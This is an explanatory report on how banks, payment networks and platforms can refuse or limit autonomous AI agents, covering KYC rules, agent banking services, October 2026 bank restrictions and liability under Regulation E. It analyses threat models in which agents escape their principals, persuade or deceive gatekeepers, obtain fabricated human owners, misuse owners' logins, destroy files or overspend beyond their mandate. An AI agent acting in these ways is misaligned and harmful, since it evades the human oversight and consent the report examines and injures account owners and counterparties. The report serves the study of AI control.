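# Banks, platforms and payment networks as gatekeepers against autonomous AI agents

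## What an agent needs from others

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software, such as browsing, buying or sending payments, with little step-by-step direction. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Much of what an agent does needs the agreement of a counterparty, such as the bank that holds the money, the shop that sells the goods or the company that rents out the server. A gatekeeper is a counterparty or intermediary that can refuse access to money, computing power, accounts, goods or websites. Banks, card networks, cloud providers and online marketplaces are gatekeepers, and they were turning away fraudsters and unwanted scrapers (programs that copy web pages in bulk) long before AI agents existed.

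These firms have begun to write rules for agents. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reported that the payments arm of China's Ant Group started work with Mastercard and Visa in September 2026 on a common way for card networks, digital wallets and marketplaces to recognise trusted agents. It also cited a McKinsey estimate that agents could orchestrate up to $5 trillion of consumer spending worldwide by 2030.

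This arrangement is the basis for a claim about AI control: an agent's power over the world depends on the consent of others, as well as on its abilities and what its principal permits. If so, even a very capable agent can do rather little when nobody will pay, host or sell to it. Otherwise, refusals by banks and platforms mostly inconvenience honest users.

### Capability and power

The claim depends on the difference between what a system is able to do and what it is in a position to do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Kapoor and Narayanan make this distinction by splitting the idea of intelligence into capability and power, and define power as "the ability to modify one's environment". They argue that growing capability may give AI systems more power, which may lead to a loss of human control. They accept that capability will probably keep growing indefinitely. According to them,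 people who expect superintelligence doubt that anyone can block the step from capability to power, and so concentrate on alignment, meaning methods that keep a powerful system from acting against human interests. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather stop very capable systems from gaining much power, and gatekeepers act at this same step.

They argue for placing defences outside the model, starting with the example of phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot tell whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the purpose is visible only in how the attacker combines many innocent-looking steps. Email filters and browser protections act at the point where the attack reaches its target. For biological weapons, they favour controls on procurement and screening, which in practice means a supplier who can refuse an order.

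Other writers distinguish power from intelligence in much the same way. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, takes power to be roughly whatever helps many kinds of agent pursue many kinds of objective, and gives money as the example. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) contrasts an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can execute trades worth millions of dollars. Both advisers could run on the same model and differ only in their access to a brokerage account. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, rejects defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, because Stalin would then have been the most intelligent person who ever lived.

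The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* as a reply to Kapoor and Narayanan. The group expects AI to start improving itself in a loop within two to ten years, ending in models so capable that any argument of the form "it can't possibly do this" fails. It argues that such a system could act on institutions as well as on code, for instance by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape. It adds that a superintelligent opponent would break the assumptions behind everyday security: that defenders know for certain who some of their friends and enemies are, that attackers spend less than a state would, and that the legal order survives the attack. Applied to gatekeepers, the objection is that a sufficiently able agent could win their consent by persuasion, deceit or payment, or find a way to do without it.

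Kapoor and Narayanan answered in September 2025, in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own technical design. That is correct, since better code does not by itself open a bank account, but it does not answer the part of the objection about skill with people. On that part, the two sides disagree about the facts. Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own interest. They note that in some tests of AI persuasion the subjects had little to lose, such as a £20 bonus that went to charity. The AI Futures Project sees no reason why AI's persuasive ability should stop at the human level, given how far the most persuasive people already exceed the average.

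For gatekeepers, the height of that ceiling matters less than what a refusal is based on. Human fraudsters already talk their way past some checks, so an agent would need only ordinary human skill to pass the same ones, and it could try far more often. A clerk who goes by how convincing applicants seem will do worse as they become more convincing. A card issuer that declines a payment because the card number has no funded account behind it is relying on a record, which persuasion cannot change, though an agent could get round the check by using someone else's account. Kapoor and Narayanan conceded in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI slowly and carefully. Caution by institutions therefore does not protect against a hostile agent unless someone it has to deal with refuses what it asks for.

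There is some evidence that agents are now limited more by permission than by ability. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) argue that until late 2025 agents were too weak at web tasks for permission to matter much, and that what an agent can now do for its user depends largely on whether other intermediaries let it in. They want wider access for agents, so they have a reason to stress how much agents are blocked. They also describe an arms race in which each new defence is soon circumvented, which suggests that many refusals do not hold for long.

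### What an agent needs and who can refuse it

The first check is to write down what a particular task requires and then, beside each item, who could say no.

| What the agent needs | Who can refuse | What a refusal amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Money: a way to hold and send it | Banks, card issuers and networks, payment processors, issuers of stablecoins (cryptocurrency tokens designed to keep the value of an ordinary currency) | Declining to open an account, rejecting a payment, freezing tokens |
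| Computing power, including access to an AI model | Cloud providers, AI companies that sell access to their models | Declining a customer, suspending service |
| Accounts | Email providers, social networks, marketplaces, other websites | Blocking a sign-up, closing an account |
| Goods and data | Sellers, marketplaces, carriers | Cancelling an order, withholding delivery |
| Labour | Workers, and the platforms where people hire them | Turning down a job, removing the advertisement for it |

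The items depend on one another. Money buys computing power, data and labour, so a bank's refusal can affect everything below money in the table. An agent often needs an account before it can buy anything. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) describes this dependence in agents based on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single operator controls. Such an agent earns money into its own wallet and spends it on the computing and storage that keep it running. If the money runs out, the agent stops, but anyone who later adds money to the wallet restarts it, so cutting off its funds only suspends it.

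How much an agent needs others to handle money depends on the payment system. In *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, Gong (2026) observes that software cannot become a counterparty in conventional finance without onboarding, an account, identity and money-laundering checks, and an agreed division of liability. On public blockchains, a software-controlled wallet can already interact with financial protocols without this account layer. Gong concludes only that this is technically possible, not that blockchain finance is safer.

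A list like this can mislead in two ways. It may include parties that could refuse an agent but don't, such as a seller that never checks its customers. It may also lead readers to count gatekeepers, though the number matters less than whether the agent can replace one that refuses. Some tasks require almost no one's cooperation. For example, an agent that sets out to delete files on a machine it already controls needs nothing more from anyone.

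### Three questions at the gate

Gatekeepers that do check may be checking for different things. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules, the legal duties to establish who a customer is, address who is responsible if a transaction goes wrong. Websites use bot detection, which relies on device, network and behaviour, to try to tell whether a visitor is a machine. A third question is whether the principal authorised a particular act. One proposed way to answer it is an agent credential, a cryptographic proof of who operates an agent or what it may do.

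People in payments already separate some of these. Gordon reported that Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, told a forum in Macau in September 2026 that financial firms now have to ask "Who's the agent? Who does it belong to? Who authorized it?" Her questions assume that the customer is a machine and don't treat that as a reason to refuse it. Many websites start from the opposite assumption, and Pattison and colleagues complain that these sites draw few distinctions between malicious bots and agents acting with a user's express permission.

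Suppose a man asks his agent to buy a printer for no more than $200. The agent uses his browser, where he is signed in to an online marketplace, and will pay with the card stored in his account. The account and the card are both in his name, so the marketplace knows who is responsible. But its bot-detection software classes the visit as automated and blocks the checkout, so the sale fails even though the buyer is real and can pay.

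Now suppose that the marketplace welcomes agents, but the man's agent misreads the page and orders a $900 model. He is still responsible, but he never authorised the purchase. It may go through if he stated his $200 limit only in his instructions to the agent, because neither the marketplace nor the card issuer knows about the limit and the payment looks like any other on his card.

A test in which a website blocks agents is evidence that the site can detect machines. It does not show whether the site would detect an agent acting outside its mandate, or an account in a false name. Similarly, strict identity checks may not stop an agent that misuses a genuine customer's account.

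Authorisation is the hardest of the three to check from outside. An institution may delegate a task to an agent that relies on a model company, a data provider and further agents. Gong argues that a check must establish whether every economically material step in that chain stayed within the principal's mandate. Approving the account or person at the start does not establish this. The principal's authorisation is also separate from the gatekeeper's permission. Pattison and colleagues note that Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service, whatever users have told their agents to do.

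A person can be responsible for what an agent agrees to even if nobody checked authorisation. *Anumati* (2026), a proposal for recording which terms an agent has accepted, cites section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law for US states. Under that section, a person is bound by a contract their electronic agent forms, even if they were unaware of it. The man with the $900 printer may have a dispute with the marketplace, but there is a person behind the purchase who can be held responsible.

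### Agents with a principal and unattached agents

An agent that signs in as its principal uses the verified name, payment history, working card and address of a person the gatekeeper has agreed to serve. An unattached agent starts with none of these. It has no principal who answers for it, because it escaped or because someone abandoned it or released it on purpose.

An AI agent without a human sponsor has few legal alternatives. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) concludes that under existing rules an "orphan" AI could not establish a corporation without legal persons to oversee the management, though it might in theory create a partnership or a limited liability company. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) concludes that ownership and guardianship, two ways of making a human answerable for an AI, both fail when there is no identifiable sponsor.

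There is little direct evidence about unattached agents. Hu and Fangting describe agents that outlive their owners, but their work is speculative design, written as a fictional technical standard from 2035. They also cite a working system, Spore.fun, which since 2024 has run agents that hold their own wallets and social-media accounts, issue tokens to fund themselves and produce successors. People launched Spore.fun, so it is better evidence of what blockchains allow than of how an agent fares with nobody behind it. Hu and Fangting predict that control over ownerless agents would shift to the services they deal with, with stablecoin issuers freezing their funds and other services refusing to deal with them. Gatekeepers would then have most of the job of controlling these agents, since oversight and liability usually presume a principal who is watching and whom others can find.

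Results about agents that use a person's identity do not transfer to agents that have no legal identity, or the reverse. When an agent books a flight with its user's account and card, the airline has accepted the user, and the booking does not show that the same software could have bought the ticket in its own right. Similarly, a bank that rejects an applicant with no legal identity has not shown that it would catch an agent presenting a real customer's details.

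Deterrence also depends on whether the agent has an owner. Pattison and colleagues report that Nikita Bier, the head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban any user who experimented with one kind of automated access. That threat works on an owner who would mind losing the account, but it has much less force against an agent whose account has no owner. A principal may also read the card statement and notice the $900 printer, whereas nobody is still monitoring an abandoned agent.

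It can be hard to tell which kind of agent one is dealing with. An agent that has escaped with its former principal's passwords looks attached until somebody revokes them. An agent may also have an owner who is not really in charge of it. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) presents case studies in which agents acted against their nominal owners' interests, including by destroying files and exhausting computing resources. The useful check is whether a particular person would take responsibility for the agent today and could stop it.

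A name on a form does not prove that an agent has a real principal. In the last stage of Hu and Fangting's fiction, an agent acquires a fabricated human owner whose documents are all in order, and the only problem officials find is that they cannot arrange a meeting with him. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that organisations refuse unregistered agents just as they decline unverified customers. Such a rule would expose a missing principal only if the registrar had verified that the principal exists.

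## Opening a bank account

An agent needs an account in somebody's name to hold money in the conventional financial system, and US rules set out what a bank must establish about the account holder. Following one application from start to finish shows where a human has to appear, and therefore how far those rules restrain an agent.

### What a US bank has to establish

US banks must have a written customer identification program. Under the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations, a bank must obtain a name, an address, an identification number and, for an individual, a date of birth before it opens an account. A company's address must be its principal place of business or another physical location. US customers give a taxpayer number, but foreigners can give a passport number instead. A new company still waiting for its taxpayer number may open an account if the bank's procedures allow it and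 the bank confirms that the company has applied.

The bank must also verify the customer's identity, though it may do so within a reasonable time after the account opens. It can rely on documents, such as a passport for an individual or certified articles of incorporation for a company, or compare the customer's answers with records from a credit bureau or public database. The rules expressly provide for customers who never appear in person. The standard is a "reasonable belief" that the bank knows the customer's true identity. The bank's procedures must cover when to refuse the account, when to close it and when to report the customer to the authorities if it cannot form that belief.

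A company's papers show that it exists but may not reveal who is behind it. Banks did not have to know who owned or controlled their corporate customers until FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, introduced a rule requiring it. FinCEN's *Customer Due Diligence Requirements for Financial Institutions* (2016) explained that this gap let criminals use the financial system anonymously. The rule, set out in the eCFR's *Beneficial ownership requirements for legal entity customers*, requires a bank to identify each individual who owns 25% or more of the company, and one individual with significant responsibility to control, manage or direct it. It calls all of these people beneficial owners. Every company covered by the rule has between one and five of them, according to a manual for bank examiners, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*. The bank collects each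 owner's name, address, date of birth, and Social Security number or other permitted number (Troutman Pepper Locke, a law firm, 2026).

The bank gets these names from the company. The person opening the account certifies the list to the best of their knowledge, and the bank may rely on it unless it knows of facts that would reasonably cast doubt on it. So the bank verifies that a named owner is a real person with matching documents, but it does not have to confirm independently that this person owns or runs the company.

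Banks used to repeat this check whenever a company opened another account. Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026) describes an order of February 13, 2026 that requires it only when a company opens its first account, when new facts cast doubt on earlier information, or when the bank's own risk procedures call for it.

Once an account is open, the bank must understand what the account is for, watch for suspicious transactions and update customer information according to risk. Zor Gorelov of the consultancy Klaros Group doubts that this works well for agents. In *Looking beyond KYC, banks now need to 'know your agent'*, he argues that monitoring systems look for departures from customary human behaviour and can misclassify an agent that moves money continually. Pape (2026) reports in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money,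 experts warn* that two industry leaders made a similar complaint about fraud and identity controls at a banking conference. Such errors could be false alarms about honest customers as easily as missed crimes. Monitoring is aimed at suspicious payments, and a payment is not suspicious merely because software decided on it.

The UK's Money Laundering Regulations 2017 follow much the same outline, with an ownership threshold of more than 25%, but are stricter about representatives. A British bank must verify the identity and authority of any person who claims to act for a customer. A US bank's procedures must provide for checking a company's signatories only when the bank cannot otherwise verify the company. The British duty concerns persons, so it does not obviously extend to software that a customer uses.

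### Why software cannot be the customer but its company can

The US rules recognise individuals and legal persons such as corporations as customers. An AI agent has no date of birth, passport or state-issued papers showing that it exists as a legal entity. When an individual opens an account for a group that is not a legal person, such as a civic club, that individual is the customer, according to Wolters Kluwer's *"Customer Identification Program" or CIP*. By the same reasoning, someone who opened an account for a piece of software would be the customer.

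A company qualifies for an account in its own name once it has articles of incorporation, an address and a taxpayer number. The bank has to know who owns and runs the company, but these rules do not require a human to choose or enter each payment. An AI agent can therefore operate a company's account, although it cannot hold one itself.

Some lawyers think that company law would allow a company with nobody in it. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), the founder of Norm Ai and Delaware's Secretary of State, cite a 2023 essay by Nay in *Science*. According to that essay, several states have no law that clearly rules out a company run entirely by an AI agent. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* is more cautious and treats an ownerless limited liability company as possible only in theory. Even if Nay is right, such a company would have trouble opening a bank account, because it could not truthfully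 name an individual with significant responsibility for running it. On this reading, banking rules are a firmer obstacle to such a company than company law.

One developer says his agent has already done most of this. Gadget Review's *AI Agent Files Its Own Company Papers and Opened a Crypto Wallet* reports that Justice Conder, who is behind the ClawBank project, says an agent named Manfred formed its own corporation. Posts under Manfred's name claim a taxpayer number and a federally insured bank account. If the account exists and the bank followed the rules, at least one human is on file as the person in control. The claim is about who filled in the forms, not who is responsible for the company.

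### What Meow's agents do

The most developed US example is Meow Technologies, a financial technology firm that in April 2026 launched accounts for agents to open and run. Grasshopper Bank provides the accounts, and Meow itself is not a bank. Meow's announcement, *AI Agents Can Now Open and Run Your Business Bank Account* (Crawford, 2026), included "complete KYC" among the things a user could do through Claude or ChatGPT. The Next Web's *Meow Technologies launches the first agentic banking platform for AI agents* (2026) described a service with "no human required to initiate any action".

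Meow's later descriptions of the process divide the work as follows.

| Step | What the agent does | What a person does |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-up | Enters an email address and fetches the passcode if it can read the inbox | Supplies the passcode if the agent cannot |
| Company details | Asks for them, submits them, and adds or removes owners and signers | Provides the facts |
| Company documents | Uploads incorporation papers and proof of the taxpayer number | Provides the documents where the agent lacks them |
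| Identity check | Sends a link and later learns whether the person passed | Photographs an identity document, takes a selfie and gives a Social Security number or equivalent |
| Access to the open account | Asks to connect | Signs in and chooses the agent's permissions |

The identity check uses remote identity verification, which checks online that a document is real and belongs to the person presenting it. Meow outsources this to another company, Plaid. *Founder Identity Verification* (Crawford, 2026) describes a process that ends with the partner bank's compliance systems returning a pass or a fail. Plaid's staff review repeated mismatches between selfie and document, and a match with a sanctions list blocks the application immediately. Meow keeps the person's documents away from the agent, partly so that a Social Security number does not end up in a language model's logs.

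An investor's account of using the service fits this sequence. In Archetype's *Meow Lets AI Agents Open and Run Bank Accounts* (2026), the writer typed one prompt and did nothing more until the agent reached the verification documents, which a human had to approve. Archetype has invested in Meow and was praising the product, so it had little reason to exaggerate the human's part. It also says the agent is not the legal account holder. Meow's *Keep Your Company Verified While Automating Banking Operations* says the same and adds that the agent is not an owner, officer or signer.

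Agents can therefore complete much of the KYC paperwork, but not the identity check. Banks verify a company and one or more people, not the agent, which only passes information between them and the bank. An agent working for a willing principal saves that person an afternoon of filling in forms, but an agent without a principal has nobody to send the identity-check link to.

The list of owners deserves more attention than the selfie. Meow lets the agent edit that list during the conversation, while the federal rule relies on an individual to certify it. Someone who confirms the list without reading it would vouch for whatever the agent entered. Everyone listed might pass the identity check even if the agent had misstated their shares or left out another owner.

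### Default limits on moving money

Passing KYC does not by itself determine what the agent may do with the account. In *Agent-Native vs. Agent-Compatible* (Arvanaghi, 2026), Meow's chief executive described three settings. An agent can have read-only access. By default, it can also prepare payments, which wait for a person's approval. If the customer opts in to full autonomy, the agent pays without asking, within limits the customer has set.

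For cards, according to Arvanaghi (2026) in *Meow's AI Agent Banking Security Architecture*, spending limits and restrictions on types of merchant replace approval of each payment, although the same article elsewhere lists card spending among the actions that require approval. If the limits are the only control, an agent with a $500 monthly card limit could spend it all on servers without anyone reviewing a single purchase.

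Meow appears to have tightened its controls on agents since the spring. In May, an agent received a key to the account once its principal had passed the identity check. According to Meow's developer documentation, the sign-up key lasts seven days and never gives access to the account, and AI assistants cannot use Meow's connection to reach the account unattended. Any transfer an assistant creates through that connection remains a draft until a person approves it on Meow's website. Meow enforces this on its own servers, so a misled or disobedient agent cannot switch it off. In April, Meow had announced that customers could approve payments inside Claude or by text message. Approval on a separate website is safer because an agent is more likely to have access to the chat or text messages than to the website.

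However, another Meow page still describes agents connected this way as fully autonomous. The descriptions conflict, so anyone assessing a particular agent should check its account permissions and try a small transfer.

All of these limits come from Meow and its customers. According to Meow's *Permissions, Toggles, and Caps*, the customer sets the maximum for each payment, the daily ceiling and the amount above which a second person must approve a payment. The federal identification rules contain no such limits for agents, and a competitor could ask for the same documents and give agents full autonomy by default. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (2026) reported in September that Ant International had also introduced a business account that agents can use to move money under set permissions.

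### A company for every agent

On May 28, 2026, Meow began offering company formation as well as accounts. In *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company*, Arvanaghi (2026) announced that each agent could run its own LLC, with its own Meow account and card. Twelve days later, in *The One-Prompt Business*, Arvanaghi (2026) wrote that fully automated LLC formation "doesn't exist yet" and advised readers to use an outside formation service, with a wait of one to two weeks for a taxpayer number. By July, Crawford described forming a Delaware LLC inside Claude by answering four questions and then verifying his identity. The service seems to have caught up with its announcement, but the contradiction is a reason not to treat a launch post as proof that something works.

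Businesses commonly use separate companies to keep the accounts of different projects apart and limit the damage if one goes wrong. When a new company opens its first account, the bank must still identify and verify the company's owners, even after the February order. But under Meow's process, a person who has verified their identity once does not have to do so again for further companies under the same profile. Someone with 20 agents could therefore have 20 companies and 20 accounts after verifying their identity with a single selfie. The bank would still have that person's name on every account, but the number of accounts can grow much faster than the person's ability to oversee them.

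The arrangement also affects who pays when an agent causes a loss. Meow's *How AI Agents Compliantly Operate Business Accounts Within KYC and AML Rules* holds the verified human controllers fully responsible for everything the account does. A version of Meow's *Terms of Service* that predates the agent service likewise made customers responsible for all transactions through their accounts. Grasshopper Bank's terms for its own AI connector, a separate product, make customers assume the risk of AI errors, and the bank disclaims responsibility for inaccuracies. These terms divide responsibility only between the customer and the provider. A stranger cheated by the agent would normally have a claim against the LLC, which exists to protect its owner's other assets from such claims. If the LLC has $300 in its account, the victim may recover only $300, even if they know who owns the company. The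 victim can have a personal claim against the owner for the owner's own wrongdoing, but needs evidence of what the owner did or authorised.

Such evidence may be hard to find. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a global system of identifiers for companies, argues that existing law can already allocate liability for agents' payments, but that practical ways to demonstrate delegated authority are missing. GLEIF has an interest in promoting better identifiers, but the gap is real, because a KYC file identifies the owner without recording what the owner told the agent to do.

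### When the responsible person is a nominee or stops watching

A nominee is someone who lends their name to a company that another person really owns or runs. The federal definition of an owner covers ownership held indirectly, through any "contract, arrangement, understanding, relationship or otherwise", so a company that lists only a nominee shareholder has left out the real owner. But the bank may accept the list unless it has a reason to doubt it. *How a fraud ring weaponized New Jersey business filings* (Pape, 2026) describes a human fraud ring that altered or invented entries in a state business registry and then opened accounts at about 30 institutions. The case shows that false company records can get past many banks, although eight people pleaded guilty in the $11 million scheme.

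Agents add a difficulty that the rule's drafters did not face. Investigators normally look behind a nominee for the person giving the orders. If an agent is giving them, there may be no such person, leaving the nominee as the only human to find. It may also be unclear whether naming the nominee was a false answer, because the rule gives presidents and chief executives as examples of people in control, and someone who really holds that office has the responsibility whether or not they use it. The later discussion of human intermediaries covers how readily people sell such help.

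An owner who loses interest breaks no rule. Suppose a man forms an LLC for an agent that runs a small online shop. He is its sole owner and manager, so he correctly gives the bank his own name. In January he reads every payment before approving it. By June he approves them all without reading them, and in October he stops signing in. Everything he told the bank is still true, and the shop's payments look much the same, so the bank has no obvious reason to ask questions.

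The settings he chose determine what happens next. If transfers need his approval, they pile up as drafts and the agent can no longer pay suppliers by transfer. A card may keep working up to its monthly limit, which could be enough to pay for the agent's computing power. If he chose full autonomy, the business continues without him for as long as it has money. The agent is then unattached in practice, though the bank's records still show a verified owner.

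Know-your-customer (KYC) checks tie an account to a responsible person but do not limit how much that person delegates to an AI agent. A useful check also establishes when the owner last refused a payment, which cards and transfers work without approval, and whether the owner would notice if the agent began spending on something new.

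## Using an owner's existing accounts

Most agents do not need to open a bank account because the person they work for already has one. An agent can sign in with the owner's password, use an open-banking connection, or spend from a card or sub-account that the owner sets aside for it. The bank's power to refuse the agent varies considerably between these routes.

### Three ways into the account

An agent with the owner's password can do nearly everything the owner can do on the bank's website, including sending money to new people. The bank sees a correct username and password. It can also use bot detection, but an agent working in the owner's own browser may look much like the owner. If the bank is suspicious, it can ask for a one-time code, hold the payment or lock the account. These measures also affect the owner, who uses the same login.

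Open banking lets a customer share account data with another company, or let that company start payments, without handing over a password. The customer signs in on the bank's own site and chooses which accounts to share, and the bank issues the company a separate digital key. The bank can see which company is connecting and can cancel the key without affecting the customer's login. But the bank may not know that an agent is involved. Many apps connect through a shared data company, which the bank may recognise without knowing what software reads the data afterwards.

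In the US, open-banking connections mostly carry information. In the UK and EU, licensed companies can also start payments with the customer's consent, and a bank may refuse them access only for objective reasons connected with unauthorised or fraudulent access. A British bank therefore has less freedom to refuse than an American one, although the right of access belongs to the licensed company, not to any agent using its service.

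A delegated card or sub-account gives the agent its own funds. The bank sees the amount and recipient of each purchase, and can freeze the card without affecting the main account. It does not see what the owner told the agent to buy, but the card networks hope to provide that information through agent credentials.

| Route | What the agent can reach | What the bank sees | What the bank can block |
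|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's login | Nearly everything the owner can | The owner's credentials, plus clues from device and behaviour | The sign-in, a payment or the whole account |
| Open-banking connection | The accounts and functions the owner agreed to share | The connected company, but perhaps not the agent | That company's access, within the limits of local law |
| Delegated card or sub-account | The card's limit or the sub-account's balance | Each payment and its recipient | A payment, a type of merchant or the card |

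The first thing to establish about an agent is which of these routes it uses, and its owner may not know. Someone who "connected" a bank account to an assistant may have typed their password into the assistant or approved access on the bank's consent page. Only the second method creates a connection that the bank can cancel separately from the owner's login.

### What the banks barred in October 2026

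In September 2026 Meta launched a personal assistant based on its Muse models, joining a growing number of AI tools that offered to help people manage money. Within weeks, several of the largest US banks announced restrictions on outside agents (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts*).

JPMorgan Chase took the broadest position, saying on its third-quarter results call that it would block AI agents from client accounts. It cited a risk of "rogue agents" that could number in the thousands. The bank is building its own tools to protect customers and will keep outside agents off its systems until those tools are ready.

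Citigroup does not allow third-party agents to log in to customer accounts or carry out transactions on its website or app. Citi said the ban was meant to protect accounts and customer information. Customers can still give certain open-banking providers limited, read-only access to their account information. An agent that gets data from one of these providers could tell a Citi customer that a bill is due, but the customer would have to pay it themselves.

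Bank of America told CNBC on October 14 that it was limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it worked out who is ultimately liable for a payment that an AI authorises. It wants a human to approve money leaving an account. It is also working with the companies that supply agents so that customers can trace money an agent has moved. This is the least restrictive position, since an agent could presumably prepare a payment for its owner to approve.

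PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported that four big banks had all said within a week that outside agents could see accounts but could not move money on their own. That summary fits Citi better than JPMorgan, whose announcement made no exception for agents that only view accounts.

A bank may also announce a ban on agents without managing to keep them out. Banks have detected personal AI agents active inside customers' accounts, according to CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts*, but nobody outside the banks knows how many they missed. To tell whether a bank limits a particular agent, a reader would need to know whether it blocks the sign-in or only forbids it in its terms.

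### Fraud, liability and idle deposits

The banks' public reasons are plausible. A person who gives a password to a badly made agent exposes the whole account, and one fault in a popular agent could affect many customers at once. If the law required refunds, the bank would pay for losses caused by software it had neither chosen nor tested.

The banks also have a lot of money at stake. The average US checking account pays 0.1% interest, while an agent could sweep idle cash into accounts that pay between 3.3% and 5%. A household with $10,000 in checking would then earn at least $330 a year instead of $10. Albu cites a report by the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo on what this could cost the banks. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on them would cost about $47 billion a year, nearly half of the three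 banks' combined annual earnings. The economist warned that losing these cheap deposits could affect lending and the wider financial system as well as bank profits.

Lenders have themselves told regulators that agents could move idle deposits into higher-yielding products, but it is unclear how much this concern explains the banks' restrictions. A rule aimed purely at fraud might allow transfers between accounts in the customer's own name and stop payments to strangers. The US announcements describe no such exception. The UK has shown that one is workable. Since 2022, its competition authority has required the largest current-account providers to support automatic sweeping between a customer's own accounts, through licensed companies and within limits that the customer approves at the start. An American bank could reply that it cannot easily confirm who owns an account at another bank.

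Bank of America's policy looks more like a response to liability than an attempt to keep deposits. Deposits sit idle largely because people never get round to moving them, and an agent that finds a better account, fills in the transfer and asks the owner to approve it with one tap removes most of the effort. A bank concerned only with keeping deposits would gain little from a rule that allowed this.

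Both motives probably matter, and the balance between them affects how long the restrictions last. Banks that mainly fear liability should loosen the restrictions once courts or legislators settle who pays for losses, but those that mainly fear losing deposits would still have a reason to keep agents out. A competitor with few idle deposits would have a reason to let them in.

### When an agent overspends

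The main US law on consumer payments is the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, which regulators implement through Regulation E. It defines an unauthorised electronic fund transfer as one that someone other than the consumer initiates without actual authority and that does not benefit the consumer. The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, until the consumer tells the bank that the person is no longer allowed to make transfers. The official commentary applies this exclusion to a family member or co-worker who goes beyond what the consumer allowed, so the consumer is fully liable for the excess.

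Suppose a woman gives an agent her bank login and tells it to spend no more than $600 a month on household bills. The agent misjudges an offer and sends $1,800 to a furniture maker as a deposit on a custom order. The payment is below the bank's daily limit, and the account has enough money to cover it. As with the $900 printer, the bank doesn't know about her $600 limit.

The owner's bank will probably not refund any of the $1,800, because she gave the agent her login and it exceeded its instructions, much as a careless relative might. She may have a claim against the furniture maker or the company that supplied the agent, but she is not entitled to the refund that Regulation E gives victims of unauthorised transfers.

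On Tuesday she tells the bank that the agent may make no more transfers. On Wednesday the agent, still signed in, sends another $700, for which she receives nothing. If a relative had done this, the transfer would be unauthorised and she would owe none of the $700. An agent makes this less certain because Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation. On one reading, the company operating the agent made the transfer, using access she had already withdrawn. On another, the agent is her own tool, and the bank might argue that she initiated the payment herself. Her notice to the bank makes that argument much weaker, but she would be safer if she also changed her password.

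The other two routes would have limited the loss in advance. With read-only open banking, the agent could not have sent any money. With a card capped at $600 a month, the issuer would have declined the $1,800 payment without needing to know her instructions.

If a thief takes over the agent, the transfer looks much more like an ordinary unauthorised one, because the woman gave her login to the agent, not to the thief. Regulation E would then limit her loss, to as little as $50 if she reported it quickly, and the commentary does not let a bank increase her share because she was careless. A bank could answer that the transfer came through a service to which she had voluntarily given access. A third case, in which a dishonest seller deceives the agent into paying, falls in between. The agent still makes the transfer with the access she gave it, so her position is weaker than if a thief had taken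 the login.

In November 2026 several banks tried to settle such cases through their terms. *AI Agent Liability* (Inteligencia, 2026) relays a TechCrunch report that Citi had made customers responsible for everything that happens through outside AI tools with access to their accounts, including what hackers do if the tool leaks the customer's credentials. PNC and Citizens made similar changes the same week, following JPMorgan and Bank of America in October. The banks say they will not reverse transactions by automated assistants, even mistaken ones. Wells Fargo's change was due to take effect on November 24, according to the Korean report *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026).

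These terms may not hold in every case. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act bars agreements that waive the rights it gives consumers, so a bank cannot use its terms to refuse a refund the Act requires. Citi's clause adds little in the case of the woman's $1,800 payment, since she would probably have lost that money anyway. In the case of the hacked agent, customers can reasonably argue that the clause conflicts with the Act. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that financial services lawyers expect agents to test the limits of consumer protection law and lead to litigation. Amazon's dispute with the AI company Perplexity, which a later section covers, is about a platform's right to refuse an agent, not who pays for an agent's mistake.

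The new terms also suggest that the October ban doesn't keep every agent out, since Citi would hardly need a clause about hacked agents if it did. PYMNTS's *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (2026) describes the change as a caution to customers, which is weaker than a technical barrier. Citi also exempts its own agents from the added liability. That may be fair, since the bank can test and monitor its own software, but it gives customers a reason to prefer an agent that is unlikely to recommend another bank.

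Regulation E protects only accounts that people hold for personal, family or household purposes, so it does not cover the business accounts that Meow offers to agents. State commercial law governs most electronic transfers from those accounts, and generally leaves the business with the loss if the bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure.

### Approval by a person in the UK and EU

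UK and EU law focuses more on how the customer gives approval. Strong customer authentication requires a bank to check at least two of three independent kinds of evidence: something the customer knows, such as a password; something the customer has, such as a phone; and something the customer is, such as a fingerprint. This generally applies when customers access their accounts online or make electronic payments. For a remote payment, the bank must also show the customer the specific amount and payee, and tie the approval to them.

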